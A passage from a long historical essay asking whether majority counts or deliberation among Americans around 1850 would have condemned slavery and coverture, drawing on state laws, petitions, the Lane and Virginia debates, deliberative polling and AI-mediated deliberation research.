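| Mississippi, 1839 | Title to slaves, but not control or profits | No | No |
| New York, 1848 | Yes, for most property | No | No |
| Kansas constitution, 1859 | Yes | Not mentioned | Equal rights over children |
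| New York, 1860 | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but legislators took back equal guardianship in 1862 |

None of these laws came near grade 4. Kansas shows how far male delegates would go under pressure. Clarina Nichols, a newspaper editor and women's rights campaigner, lobbied the delegates at its convention. A report that the *Lowell Citizen & News* reprinted in August 1859 said women would have equal property rights and an equal voice in running the common schools, and called the experiment "not very hazardous". The delegates still kept the general vote for men.

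Voters seldom voted on wives' property, and when they did, it was part of a larger proposal. In 1847 Wisconsin's voters rejected, by 20,231 to 14,119, a constitution that would have protected wives' property but also banned banks. California's voters approved a constitution that protected it in 1849. Going by what legislatures did, a designer counting only voters' opinions in 1850 would probably have got grade 1 in most states, at least in a weak form, and nothing higher.

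### Indiana's convention, 1850–51

Indiana's delegates argued at length about wives' property while rewriting the state's constitution. Robert Dale Owen, a former congressman, proposed a clause giving married women property rights separate from their husbands'. It covered only women who married in the future, but Daniel Kelso got the other delegates to extend it to women who were already married.

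Some delegates were appalled. *Advanced Ideas* (Boomhower 2017) quotes one who asked whether it was necessary to "explode a volcano under the foundation of the family union". Others had seen inheritance law leave widows badly off and wanted to fix that, but worried that separate property would set husbands and wives against each other. Some would have let a wife keep what she inherited but not what she bought.

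Delegates voted on the clause, but the best-known tally is hard to interpret. Dickson, John and Wyman, in *Lawyers and Judges as Framers of Indiana's 1851 Constitution*, give it as 75 yeas to 55 nays. They add that lawyers opposed reform by 30 to 16 but were no more conservative on the subject than the convention as a whole. If the 75 had favored reform, the other delegates would have supported it by 59 to 25, which would make the lawyers much more conservative. The 75 may instead have voted for a motion against the clause. Either 42 or 58 percent of those voting therefore supported the clause, so opinion was fairly evenly split.

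In the end, the delegates left the clause out. According to a Library of Congress catalog record, Indiana adopted it, but both Dickson and colleagues and the Indiana State Library's *Robert Dale Owen's Law of Descents* report that it failed. Owen then won election to the legislature and wrote a law, passed in May 1852, that gave widows a share of their husbands' property to own outright. Before that, a childless man's siblings or cousins could inherit most of his property ahead of his wife.

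Two other proposals at the convention would have affected later majorities. One would have barred the legislature from ever passing a law "impairing the unity" of marriage (Associated Press 2014). Unity was the lawyers' word for the idea behind coverture, so this could have put the doctrine beyond the reach of a majority, as Kentucky had just done with slavery. The other, from William Steele, would have secured the right of white women aged 18 and over to petition for laws that protected their interests. This would have given legislators at least some way to find out what women wanted, though neither proposal would have given women a vote.

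Indiana's male voters approved the constitution in August 1851, with 76 percent in favor. The delegates had let them vote separately on keeping Black people out of the state, which 81 percent supported, but not on wives' property.

Counting the delegates' votes also misses what the reformers would have asked for if they had thought they could get it. Owen later told Susan B. Anthony that he had not raised women's suffrage because it would have been "utterly unavailing", but at the time his silence would have looked like opposition.

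### If women had voted

The 1850 census counted 11,354,216 women and girls, or 49 percent of the population. A majority of everyone counted was 11,595,939. If all the women and girls had voted against coverture, they would have needed only 241,723 male votes to reach a majority, or about 2 percent of men and boys.

Coverture didn't apply to enslaved people, so a designer might have counted only free people. If all free women had opposed coverture, they would then have needed 2.4 percent of free men to join them to form a majority. Including enslaved people barely changes this figure because there were almost as many enslaved women as enslaved men.

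Unanimity is the important assumption here. The table shows how quickly the number of men needed goes up without it, using the whole population.

| Women who oppose coverture | Men needed for a majority |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 2% |
| 75% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 74% |

For every percentage point of support that opponents of coverture lost among women, they needed almost one more among men. The result therefore depends heavily on which grade the question was about. If 42 percent of men nationwide had supported wives' property rights, as in the lowest reading of Indiana's vote, grade 1 would have passed with the support of 58 percent of women. It seems quite likely that at least that many women would have supported it.

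Grade 4 is much harder because it includes the vote. Kansas held the first state referendum on women's suffrage in 1867, and about 31 percent of the men who voted said yes. With that level of male support, about 69 percent of women would have had to say yes to bring overall support to half. Male support in 1850 was probably lower, so the women's share would have had to be higher.

### What women asked for

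No one surveyed women in 1850, but there were petitions and meetings. Ernestine Rose, a Polish-born reformer in New York, started collecting signatures for a married women's property law in 1836 and got five in five months. In 1846, six women in northern New York asked the state's constitutional convention for the vote. In July 1848, about 300 people came to a women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, three months after New York passed its property act.

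The organizers' statement there, the Declaration of Sentiments, said that the law made a married woman "civilly dead" and took even her wages. Sixty-eight women and 32 men signed it. Suffrage was the only demand the meeting didn't approve unanimously. Some of the signers asked to have their names removed after newspapers mocked the convention. The people who attended weren't typical of the public, and even among them about two-thirds didn't sign.

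Petitioners in New York soon began to ask for suffrage separately. A University of Rochester page on the women's rights movement describes a February 1854 notice in which William Henry Channing, a Unitarian minister, asked men and women to sign two petitions, one for equal rights in wages and children and the other for suffrage. In a state of more than three million people, about 6,000 signed the first and about 4,000 the second, so at least 2,000 people wanted to change a wife's legal position but did not sign for the vote. In 1856 a legislative committee replied to the petitioners with a joke about women already getting the best seat in the carriage.

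Indiana was similar. In 1859, Mary Thomas presented the state's legislators with a petition for equal property rights and the vote, signed by about a thousand people. Indiana Public Media's *Public Jollification* describes the session as packed and rowdy. The legislators referred the petition to a committee, which said the time wasn't right.

These numbers are tiny next to the hundreds of thousands of signatures that women helped collect against slavery in the 1830s. American women knew how to run a petition campaign, so if most of them hated coverture, it is a little surprising that so few signed against it.

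But a husband might take his wife's signature on a petition against coverture as a complaint about him. The antislavery campaign also had a large national organization, while a few dozen volunteers circulated the New York petitions. Some supporters hid their names. In 1851, Sarah Parke Morrison published a poem praising Owen in an Indianapolis newspaper and signed it "Fannie" because she feared her community's reaction, according to the Indiana Historical Bureau's *Reluctant Renegade*. Other Indiana women were bolder. The poet Sarah Bolton wrote newspaper articles supporting Owen's clause and organized a tribute to him after it failed, according to the Encyclopedia of Indianapolis' *Women's Rights and Suffrage*.

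Stanton and colleagues give a simpler explanation: most women were too busy and too isolated to work out an opinion and compare it with other women's. If that's right, many women in 1850 would have had no settled view on coverture, and their answers would have depended heavily on how the question was worded. A farmer's wife might well have said yes to keeping the money her father left her and no to "abolishing the unity of marriage".

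### Suffrage and the Massachusetts vote of 1895

Women's views on suffrage are better documented than their views on coverture, but they are a poor substitute because the two questions were different. Single women and widows were free of coverture and still could not vote. New Jersey had let some of them vote until 1807, if they owned enough property, while coverture kept most wives from qualifying.

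People could also support property rights for wives but oppose women's suffrage. Sarah Josepha Hale, who edited *Godey's Lady's Book*, a very popular women's magazine, called it barbarous for the law to give a wife's property to her husband, but she didn't want women to vote. Later opponents of suffrage often cited the property acts as proof that men would look after women's interests even if women couldn't vote.

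On November 5, 1895, Massachusetts held the first large vote on suffrage that included women. It was an advisory vote on whether women should vote in town and city elections. Women could take part if they had registered to vote for school committees, which Massachusetts already allowed. The proposal lost by 187,837 to 109,174, according to Ballotpedia's *1895 ballot measures*.

Officials counted the women's ballots separately. About 96 percent of women voted yes (22,204 to 861), as did 32 percent of men. The proposal would have passed if each woman's vote had counted as 4.7 votes.

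The women who voted were overwhelmingly in favor, but few voted. Well over half a million women in Massachusetts could have registered, and fewer than one in twenty-five of them voted yes. Opponents concluded that the rest didn't want the vote. According to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Massachusetts Debates a Woman's Right to Vote*, women had founded an association against suffrage that same year, and it claimed that "the great majority" of women were on its side. A leaflet in the Lewis Suffrage Collection's *No woman suffrage vote* argued that women should not get the vote until a majority of them wanted it.

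The low turnout doesn't prove that either. Women had to register in advance for an election that would change nothing by itself, and those who disapproved of women voting had a good reason to stay home. Others may have stayed home because they were indifferent, their husbands disapproved or the walk was long. By 1915 the association had 37,000 women as members, according to Mass Moments, but they were a small part of the state's female population. Most women in Massachusetts left no record of their opinion, so a designer who put them all on one side would have been guessing.

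The vote is even weaker evidence about opinion in 1850, because it came 45 years later, in a state that had let wives keep their earnings since the 1850s. But it does show how badly a count can go wrong when most of the people whose opinions it is meant to measure don't answer.

### Why giving wives more weight settles less

Giving more weight to the votes of those affected would have helped end slavery, because enslaved people were nearly unanimous against it. The all-affected principle gives a much less clear answer on coverture, because both spouses had an obvious stake in it and there were as many husbands as wives.

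Suppose a designer counted only married people and gave each wife's vote *k* times the weight of a husband's. Let *w* be the share of wives who opposed coverture and *h* the share of husbands who did. Coverture then loses when

*k*(2*w* − 1) > 1 − 2*h*

If 30 percent of husbands and 60 percent of wives opposed coverture, each wife's vote would have had to count more than twice as much as a husband's for a count to reject it. If 55 percent of wives opposed it, each wife's vote would have had to count more than four times as much. If exactly half of wives opposed it, no weight would have been enough, because the wives' votes would have canceled out and the husbands would have decided. If most wives supported coverture, giving their votes more weight would have helped to keep it.

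Angell and Huseby's proposal to weight votes by how much each person has at stake looks more promising. Coverture did the most harm to wives whose husbands drank, gambled, beat them or left. Legislators noticed this early. Maine gave property rights to deserted wives in 1823 and Massachusetts did so in 1835, according to Moncrief's *The Mississippi Married Women's Property Act Of 1839*. These women would presumably have opposed coverture more often than happily married ones, and weighting by stakes would have given their votes the most influence.

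But a happily married woman also had a lot at stake. Her husband could go bankrupt or start drinking next year, and by then she would already have lost control of her property. A designer who gave her a low weight because she had no complaints would be measuring her luck so far rather than her exposure to the law. If she were given as much weight as the deserted wife, though, the result would again depend on what most wives thought.

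Mississippi's act settled who held title to enslaved people and who had to agree before a couple sold them. The enslaved people had far more at stake than either spouse, but they were not legally married, so a vote of husbands and wives would have left them out.

### Discounting what women said

Several writers at the time argued that a wife's approval of coverture should not count for much. The English philosopher Harriet Taylor Mill made this argument in *Enfranchisement of Women* (1851), in reply to the objection that women didn't want equality. She wrote that "custom hardens human beings to any kind of degradation" by deadening whatever in them would resist it, and that women had learned to think of their subordination as an honor.

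John Stuart Mill, her second husband, developed the point in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). He wrote that men wanted women's affection as well as their obedience, so they had brought girls up from early childhood to believe that a good woman gives way to others. He also observed that people under a long-established power complain first about its abuses and only later about the power itself. Stanton and colleagues observed much the same of American women, who had first asked for particular wrongs to be put right. On this view, a woman in 1850 who asked only for her inheritance might have been at an early stage of rejecting coverture altogether.

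Philosophers now call these adaptive preferences, meaning preferences that people form by adjusting to a bad situation. The idea is plausible, and surely some wives in 1850 had learned not to want what they could not have. But it is dangerous because it lets the designer of a count exclude answers based on his own view of coverture. Suppose that of 100 wives, 30 want to end coverture, 50 are content with it and 20 have no opinion. Coverture survives by 50 to 30. If the designer decides that the 50 have adapted to oppression and excludes them, coverture loses by 30 to 0, even though no woman has changed her answer.

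If people in power can set aside what others say because custom has shaped it, they can use the same argument on anyone. Harriet Taylor Mill's essay illustrates this danger. To show that people may not want what is good for them, she gave the example of Asians, who she said did not want political liberty. Her husband worked for the East India Company, which ruled much of India without asking Indians, and he defended that kind of rule.

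The philosopher Uma Narayan criticizes the habit of treating women in traditional communities as dupes. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), she discusses women in Old Delhi who live in seclusion and wear the veil in public. Many dislike parts of the practice but keep to it, because they value the standing it gives them and know what they would lose by giving it up. Narayan thinks one can respect that choice and still object to how few options the women have.

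Her account fits many wives in 1850. A husband owed his wife support, and she had few ways to earn a living without him. She could reasonably fear that if the law made her his equal, it would also stop requiring him to support her. Such a woman would sensibly have answered "no" to ending coverture, but a designer could have learned very little from that answer about whether she would have chosen coverture if she could have had support without it.

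People's behavior gives some evidence of their opinion of coverture, as it did with slavery. The trusts that rich families set up for their daughters suggest that people who could afford to avoid part of coverture wanted to. The historian Mary Beard argued in *Woman as a Force in History* (1946) that the reformers had exaggerated women's subjection because they overlooked such arrangements. She had a point about wealthy women, but a trust didn't help a woman who had no property beyond the wages she would earn.

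Widows are better evidence, because they had lived under coverture and then outside it. Suzanne Lebsock found in *The Free Women of Petersburg* (1984), a study of one Virginia town, that wealthier widows were less likely to remarry than poorer ones, who perhaps needed the money. The wealthier widows may have had other reasons for staying single, and most were no longer young. Still, they could afford to choose, and many chose to keep control of their own affairs.

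None of this evidence is nearly as strong as the fact that half a million enslaved people left their owners during the Civil War. The evidence about wives supports the idea that many would have kept their property if the choice had been easy, but it is a much weaker guide to whether they wanted full equality.

### Marriage law in other countries

In 1850, coverture applied mainly in England, Wales, Ireland, the United States and some British colonies. Roughly 45 million people lived under it, or about 4 percent of the world's population. Britain overturned much of it only with acts of 1870 and 1882 (Burt 2020, *Reforming the Married State*), so an English designer in 1850 would have found no better model at home.

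Some other legal systems gave wives much more control over property, as the table shows.

| Legal system | A wife's property | Her position otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English common law | Husband took her movable property and managed her land | Could not contract or sue alone |
| Russian law | She kept it and managed it | Owed her husband obedience and needed his permission to live apart |
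| Islamic law | She kept it, along with her earnings and her marriage gift | Her husband could divorce her at will and take up to four wives |
| French Civil Code | Usually under her husband's management | Owed him obedience and needed his authorization to sue |

Since the middle of the eighteenth century, Russian noblewomen had controlled their own estates, including the serfs who lived on them. The law mattered less to peasants, who followed local custom. Under Islamic law a wife could buy, sell, lend and sue in her own name, and court records from Ottoman cities show women doing all of these. But a daughter inherited half of what a son did, and a husband who supported his wife could expect her obedience.

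Russian and Islamic law thus met the first two grades for coverture and part of the third, but were nowhere near the fourth. A wife could be free of most of the English doctrine and still be subordinate in other ways.

A count of the world's people by their country's law would probably have rejected the rule that a husband takes his wife's money. China is the main reason for doubt, because its law put household property under a senior man, and a villager there might not have found coverture very strange. The same count would have supported a husband's authority over his wife by an enormous margin, since no large country treated the two as equals in 1850. A wife in Cairo could sue her husband over a debt, which a wife in Boston could not do, but her husband could end the marriage by saying a few words.

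## Would deliberation have changed the verdict?

All the counts so far took people's opinions as they stood, including opinions they had never been asked to defend. Many political theorists think a group should discuss a question before voting on it. A designer who agreed could have an AI system learn from the judgments people reach after discussion, hoping that people would have given up bad arguments for slavery or coverture once somebody answered them. Americans argued about slavery constantly in the decades before 1850, which gives us some evidence of what discussion did.

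### What deliberation requires

Most accounts of good deliberation include four conditions:

- **Inclusion.** Everyone whom the decision binds can take part, in person or through someone they chose.
- **Equal voice.** Each participant can speak, object and expect an answer.
- **Information.** Participants know the relevant facts, including what life is like for the people most affected.
- **Freedom from threat.** Nobody has to fear punishment for what they say.

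Some theorists also restrict the arguments that people may use. *Deliberation and Emancipation* (Yaure 2018) explains the philosopher John Rawls's version. Anyone who proposes terms of cooperation must think that others, as free and equal citizens, could reasonably accept those terms without being dominated or manipulated. Rawls thought that no argument for holding slaves or for denying women the vote could pass this test.

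If a designer in 1850 had adopted Rawls's test, it would have ruled out slavery and most of coverture before any discussion began. But the test assumes that everyone is free and equal, which slaveholders denied, so the discussion would have added nothing. We learn more by treating the four conditions as rules about who takes part and how, and then seeing what people concluded.

No debate of the period met all four conditions.

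| Debate | Inclusion | Equal voice | Information | Freedom from threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane Seminary, 1834 | One formerly enslaved student, no women | Partial | Good | Yes, for a few months |
| Virginia legislature, 1832 | White men only | Among delegates | Poor on slaves' views | Partial |
| World Anti-Slavery Convention, 1840 | Some formerly enslaved men, no women | Among men | Good on slavery | Mostly |
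| Fuller and Wayland, 1844–45 | Two white ministers | Yes | Mostly Scripture | Yes |

### Lane Seminary, 1834

Lane Seminary in Cincinnati, across the river from Kentucky, trained young men to be Presbyterian ministers. One of its students, Theodore Weld, was already an antislavery campaigner. According to Thomas's *Theodore Weld* (1950), he was the only firm abolitionist there when he enrolled. Most of the others thought slavery was in some way wrong but preferred gradual methods, and many belonged to a society that supported colonization, the plan to send free Black Americans to Africa.

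In February 1834 the students debated for eighteen evenings, two and a half hours each, according to Miami University's *The Stanton Brothers at Lane Theological Seminary*. They spent nine evenings on whether the people of the slave states had a duty to abolish slavery immediately, and nine on whether Christians should support colonization. Eighteen of the participants came from slaveholding families, and one owned slaves himself. William Allan, who stood to inherit slaves in Alabama, described how people there treated them.

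James Bradley, the one Black student who spoke, had come to the United States on a slave ship as a child and later bought his freedom. Walnut Hills Stories' *Lane Seminary Debates* quotes his answer to the worry that freed people could not support themselves. He said enslaved people already supported themselves, and their master and his family "into the bargain".

After the first nine evenings, all but four or five undecided students voted for immediate abolition. The students later rejected colonization almost unanimously. They had moved from grade 1, that slavery is wrong, to grade 3, that it should end where it exists. Some went further in practice, opening schools for Black residents of Cincinnati and boarding with Black families, and they refused to stop when the faculty warned them about public opinion.

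The debate probably caused only part of this change. Weld had started winning students over in private months earlier, beginning with Allan. In a letter excerpted in The Liberator Files' *Letter from Weld, Lane Seminary, March 18, 1834*, he wrote that there had been no immediate abolitionists at Lane eight months before. The change since then includes the effect of his private talks, and nobody polled the students just before the debate opened. Weld also spoke for two whole evenings, while one supporter of colonization, John Pierce, at first refused to attend.

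The choice of participants mattered even more. They were future ministers who already thought slavery wrong, so nobody had to persuade them of grade 1 and nobody argued that slavery was good. Since they met in Ohio, they were also voting on what other states should do about slavery. The slaveholders' heirs among them are the best evidence that discussion can change minds, because abolition would have cost them money. But slaveholders' sons who chose to study for the ministry in a free state were hardly typical.

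The trustees soon ended the students' freedom to discuss slavery. Fifteen of the twenty-six were business or professional men with dealings in the South. They ordered the antislavery society to disband and let a committee dismiss any student without giving a reason. In an 1834 statement, The Liberator's *Defence of the Students*, the students who left objected that these rules let them discuss only questions the public had already settled. In the faculty's own account, *Statement of the Faculty Concerning the Late Difficulties in the Lane Seminary*, Beecher blamed the students for ignoring their teachers' advice and provoking public feeling. According to Oberlin College's *The Lane Debates*, many of the students moved to Oberlin, a new college in northern Ohio, on the condition that it admit Black students.

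### Virginia, 1831–32

In August 1831, Nat Turner led a revolt of enslaved people in Southampton County, Virginia, that killed about 55 white people. White Virginians killed many more Black people in response, most of whom had nothing to do with the revolt. The legislature then received many petitions. One, reproduced in the Nat Turner Project's *Petition from the Citizens of Hanover County*, asked for the removal of every Black person in the state, free or enslaved.

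For two weeks in January 1832, the House of Delegates argued openly about ending slavery. *Partus Sequitur Ventrem*, a chapter of a 1997 Virginia Tech thesis, gives a detailed account. A committee made up almost entirely of slaveholders had been considering the petitions in private. William Goode, a proslavery delegate, brought the subject onto the floor by moving to take the petitions away from the committee. Goode thought that even discussing emancipation was dangerous because slaves were "an active and intelligent class" who were following what the legislature did, but the chapter doesn't record him suggesting that anyone ask for their views.

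Thomas Jefferson Randolph, a grandson of the former president, answered with a plan for gradual emancipation. Children born to enslaved women on or after July 4, 1840, would become the state's property, women at 18 and men at 21. The state would then hire them out until their earnings covered the cost of sending them out of the country. The plan would have freed nobody alive in 1832. Owners could avoid the loss by selling the children out of Virginia before they came of age.

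The House voted on January 25. The Nat Turner Project's *General Assembly Vote, January 25, 1832* reproduces the official roll calls. A motion to postpone the subject indefinitely failed by 60 to 71. Then William Preston's amendment, which said only that it was expedient to pass some law for the abolition of slavery, failed by 58 to 73. All sixty delegates who had voted to postpone the subject voted against the amendment, as did thirteen who had voted to keep discussing it. One of the thirteen was Robert Powell, a slaveholder who had told the House he doubted any member would deny that slavery was an evil.

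The delegates finally agreed on a compromise by 65 to 58. They called slavery's effects a great evil, put the removal of free Black people first, and postponed any action on slaves until "a more definite development of public opinion". According to Nat Turner Project's *Debates over Slavery*, the legislature cut back slaves' privileges and looked for ways to get rid of free Black Virginians.

The vote was close enough that the choice of delegates could have changed it, since Preston's amendment would have passed if eight delegates had switched sides. Most of its support came from the west, where there were fewer slaves. The counties west of the Blue Ridge had about 46 percent of white Virginians, but the state constitution gave them 56 of the 134 seats. Seats in proportion to white population would have given them five or six more. Even if all of those seats had gone from opponents of the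 amendment to supporters, it would still have lost, by about 64 to 67.

Seating Black Virginians would have made far more difference. They were about 43 percent of the state's population in 1830, so a proportional share of the House's 134 seats would have been about 57. If all 57 Black delegates had supported the amendment, it would have needed only 11 votes from the other 77 delegates to reach a majority of the House. It would have received 34 at the rate white delegates actually supported it. Black delegates might well have refused Randolph's plan afterwards, since it freed nobody then living and deported those it later freed, but voting for Preston's amendment wouldn't have committed them to that plan.

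Two weeks of argument among the actual delegates seems to have hardened opinion. The governor, who privately wanted gradual abolition, noted in *Diary of Governor John Floyd, February 1832* that eastern members had voted down a loan for improvements in revenge for the slavery debate. The thesis *Can These Be The Sons of Their Fathers* (1997) argues that the debate also transformed the case for slavery. Defenders had usually called slavery a necessary evil, and having to answer a serious proposal for abolition pushed them towards a bolder defense.

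### Fuller and Wayland, 1844–45

Two Baptist ministers had perhaps the most courteous exchange on slavery of the period. Richard Fuller, a slaveholder in Beaufort, South Carolina, wrote to a Baptist newspaper in November 1844 to deny that slavery was a sin in itself. Francis Wayland, the president of Brown University in Rhode Island, answered him in eight letters, and Fuller replied in six. They called each other "My Dear Brother", criticized the abolitionists' harsh tone, and published the correspondence together as a book.

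Roberts's *Scripture in the Public Forum* describes how both men also took the Bible as a perfect guide to duty, and how Wayland hoped they would agree once they had worked out what it taught. Fuller argued that God had permitted slavery in the Old Testament and tolerated it in the New, so slavery could not be wrong in itself, though cruelty to slaves was. Wayland replied that God had revealed moral truth gradually, and that permission given to an ancient people did not override the command to love one's neighbor. Neither persuaded the other, though their shared premise should have helped. In May 1845, Southern Baptists broke away and formed their own convention, mainly over whether slaveholders could be missionaries.

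Roberts blames the failure on Fuller's literal reading of Scripture. That explains why the argument stalled, but it doesn't address who was missing from the debate. Fuller could have gone on disagreeing with a college president in Rhode Island indefinitely without losing anything by it. Most members of his own church in Beaufort were enslaved, and these fellow Baptists could have told him whether the slavery he knew was separable from the cruelty he condemned.

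Even if Wayland had won, the exchange would also have been of little use to a designer, because he thought slavery should end through the gradual influence of Christian teaching on slaveholders. A discussion between two people can't end far outside the range of views they bring to it unless one of them has an unusual change of heart.

### The World Anti-Slavery Convention, 1840

Abolitionists did no better on women's equality. In June 1840, about 400 delegates met in London at a convention called by a British antislavery society. Some, such as Henry Beckford of Jamaica, had once been slaves. Several American societies had sent women, including Lucretia Mott, a Quaker minister from Philadelphia who had worked against slavery for years.

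The men spent much of the first day arguing over whether to seat the women. Wendell Phillips of Massachusetts moved to admit everyone an antislavery society had sent. His opponents answered that seating women would offend English custom, expose the convention to ridicule and distract it from slavery, and some ministers said it would violate God's will. The men voted down Phillips's motion by a large majority. The women could listen from behind a barrier but could not speak, including in the debate over whether to seat them.

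These participants were about as well informed and committed to human equality as any large group of men in 1840. Their discussion of slavery had taken them to grade 3 or higher, but it had not prepared most of them to accept even a small part of equality between the sexes. James Birney, whom Weld had talked out of supporting colonization in 1834, opposed seating the women. So a designer can't assume that a group that deliberates well about one institution will deliberate well about another, especially when the group's members benefit from the second.

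Admitting the women who came would not have changed the vote. The societies had sent only a handful of women, so men would still have had an overwhelming majority. To give women equal influence, the organizers would have had to change who chose the delegates. Indiana's convention ten years later, which left wives' property rights out of the constitution, was also made up entirely of men.

Elizabeth Cady Stanton was at the London convention with her husband, Henry, who had been one of the Lane students. She later wrote that women's exclusion there led her and Mott to plan a meeting on women's rights. At Seneca Falls in 1848, women could speak and vote, and the demand for suffrage passed narrowly after she and Frederick Douglass argued for it. This vote is the best evidence from the period that including women could change a result, but the people who came to a women's rights convention were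 not typical of the public.

### What deliberation does to ordinary people

The historical debates had no control groups, and few recorded what participants thought beforehand. Modern researchers have measured the effects of deliberation more carefully. In a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed, they survey a random sample of the public, then invite the same people to spend a few days discussing the subject. Participants read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with a moderator and question experts from different sides. The researchers then repeat the survey.

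Opinions can change substantially during deliberation. In 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 registered American voters to Texas to deliberate for a long weekend. Beforehand, 79 percent of the Republicans agreed that undocumented immigrants should have to go home before applying to live in the United States, compared with 40 percent afterwards. A 2007 deliberative poll in Bulgaria asked about the Roma, whose treatment Talat and colleagues used as a present-day example of majority prejudice. The share of participants who thought Roma should live in separate neighborhoods fell from 43 to 21 percent.

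These results are encouraging for deliberation, particularly the American one, because participants became more sympathetic to undocumented immigrants, who could not have been in a sample of registered voters. But the participants weren't deciding anything. A Republican who changed his mind in Texas risked no property by doing so, while a Virginia delegate who supported abolition was putting his own property and his neighbors' at risk.

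Discussion can also push people further in the direction they already lean, which psychologists call group polarization. Members hear more arguments for the side most of them favor, and some shift to keep the group's approval. In 1970, David Myers and George Bishop sorted American high school students into groups with high, medium and low prejudice and had each group discuss racial questions. The gap between the high- and low-prejudice groups grew. In 2005, Cass Sunstein and colleagues found a similar pattern among about sixty Colorado residents. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal on subjects such as climate change, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative.

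Lane fits this pattern, since a group that mostly thought slavery was wrong came to think it should end immediately. A group of planters' sons in Charleston, talking for eighteen evenings, would more likely have moved the other way. Deliberative polls are designed to prevent polarization by mixing participants at random and giving both sides' arguments equal time, and they often succeed. But a random sample of the South Carolina electorate in 1850 would have consisted only of white men, nearly all of whom favored slavery.

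If 20 percent of white Americans favored abolition in 1850, deliberation would have had to win over another 30 percent of them to reach half in a count of white people alone. In a count of the whole population, support from about 41 percent of white people was enough, so it would have had to win over only another 21 percent. The Bulgarian poll moved opinion on housing by about that much, but opinions that people's livelihoods depended on would presumably have been harder to move.

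### Could an AI mediator have helped?

Researchers have begun to use AI systems to run parts of a deliberation. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with one they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. About 5,700 people in Britain took part, mostly in small groups. Each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's shared view, and the system predicted how each member would rank them and chose the one with the broadest support. Members criticized that statement, and the model revised it.

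Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups became less divided. The revised statements also gave dissenters' criticisms somewhat more weight than the dissenters' share of the group. That is an improvement on simple majority rule, and a system like this could have helped someone who was shy or wrote badly argue as forcefully as Weld did.

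It would have been much less useful to people outside the group. Virginia's delegates agreed on a shared statement on their own in 1832, and a good mediator working with the same men might have produced the same compromise faster and with more votes. Recent public consultation projects carry a similar risk. In 2025, nearly 8,000 people took part in an online exercise about the future of Bowling Green, Kentucky. AI tools helped sort their proposals, and the organizers highlighted ideas that at least 80 percent supported. Kentucky voters rejected even very mild plans for emancipation in 1849, so a search for 80 percent agreement there would not have identified abolition as a shared position.

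AI mediation can also affect who joins a deliberation. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch ran a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, published in 2025, and found that people were less willing to take part in a deliberation, and expected it to be worse, if AI would help run it. People who thought well of AI were less put off, so the participants in such a deliberation could differ from the public.

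### Anderson's argument about power

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that better discussion among powerful people would rarely have been enough. In her view, moral principles are tools for working out what people owe each other, and power distorts how people use them. Someone who can ignore complaints with impunity comes to think that nobody has a valid one. In *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), she applies this to the campaign against American slavery. White abolitionists' appeals to the Golden Rule and to the equality of all people before God largely failed.

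They failed because slaveholders could accept the principle and dispute how it applied. A planter asked to treat others as he would want to be treated could reply that if he were a slave, he would want a kind master. Fuller accepted the duty to love his neighbor but denied that slavery violated it. Anderson thinks people correct such biases more reliably when those they have wronged confront them directly and make themselves hard to ignore. This usually takes organized, disruptive action such as strikes, mass escapes or revolts.

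She also compares moral inquiry to science in Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018). Societies can test a principle by trying to live by it. But in *The Quest for Free Labor*, a lecture on what followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, Anderson (2014) stresses that everyone affected should help to design the experiment and interpret its results. In Jamaica, for example, planters took the fall in sugar production after emancipation as proof that free labor had failed. Many of the freed people had left the plantations to farm their own land, so for them the fall was partly a sign of success.

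Douglass went further and questioned whether Black Americans should join such debates at all. In his speech of July 5, 1852, he refused to argue that slavery was wrong, saying that everyone already knew their own enslavement would be wrong. Yaure draws a general objection from Douglass and from Martin Delany, another Black abolitionist. Debating whether Black people are equal treats their equality as an open question, and it lets the other side say that a Black speaker can't take part as an equal until the question is settled. The women in London in 1840 faced the same problem. Yaure adds that Douglass thought a Black speaker could get around this problem by simply declaring that he belonged to the moral community, while Delany thought white listeners would hear the declaration as one more claim to dispute.

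Critics of Anderson object that she draws a strong general conclusion from too few cases. Her 2015 article relies mainly on the United States. Adding Haiti and Jamaica strengthens the evidence less than it seems to, because all three cases concern slavery in the Americas and events in each influenced the others. Some groups have also gained protection without organizing. For example, Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. If the powerful could be corrected only by the people or animals they oppress, there would be little hope for animals or very young children.

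The British campaign against the slave trade is a mixed case. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes Anderson's example of John Newton, a devout man who captained slave ships with a clear conscience and came to regret it only once an abolitionist movement was challenging the trade. His case supports her view that private reflection is weak. But the movement that reached Newton in the 1780s consisted mostly of free British people, though former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano wrote and spoke for it.

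Virginia also complicates Anderson's argument. Turner's revolt forced the legislature to discuss slavery in public, which years of polite criticism had not done. But it also frightened many white Virginians into wanting harsher laws, which they got. Resistance there started the debate but did not decide it, because the people who resisted had no votes in the House. At Lane, by contrast, students changed their minds in a prayerful discussion without disruption. So Anderson is probably right that debate among the powerful seldom corrects a bias they profit from, but Lane suggests that it sometimes can, and the evidence is too thin to say how often.

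### Who would have needed to be in the room?

Any answer is a judgment about events that never happened. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview that discusses the pitfalls of historical counterfactuals, Brown traces the timing of Britain's campaign against the slave trade to the American Revolution and its aftermath. If the timing depended that much on outside events, nobody can be confident what a different set of delegates would have done in a given year.

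With that caution, seating Black Americans in proportion to their numbers would probably have done the most to change the verdict on slavery. In Virginia in 1832, their votes would very likely have carried a resolution for abolition. In a national assembly they would have held less than one-sixth of the seats, so they would also have needed to persuade many white delegates. James Bradley moved his audience at Lane to tears, but they already thought slavery was wrong. Seating more white men who owned no slaves would have helped much less, because some of them, as Kentucky's voters showed, had little desire for emancipation.

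Seats alone would not have met the fourth condition. An enslaved delegate who had to go home to his owner after the session could not have spoken freely. The man who gave Edward Lloyd an honest answer on the road in Maryland lost his home for it. For enslaved people to deliberate safely, a government would first have had to take away their owners' power to punish or sell them, which would have ended much of slavery before the debate began.

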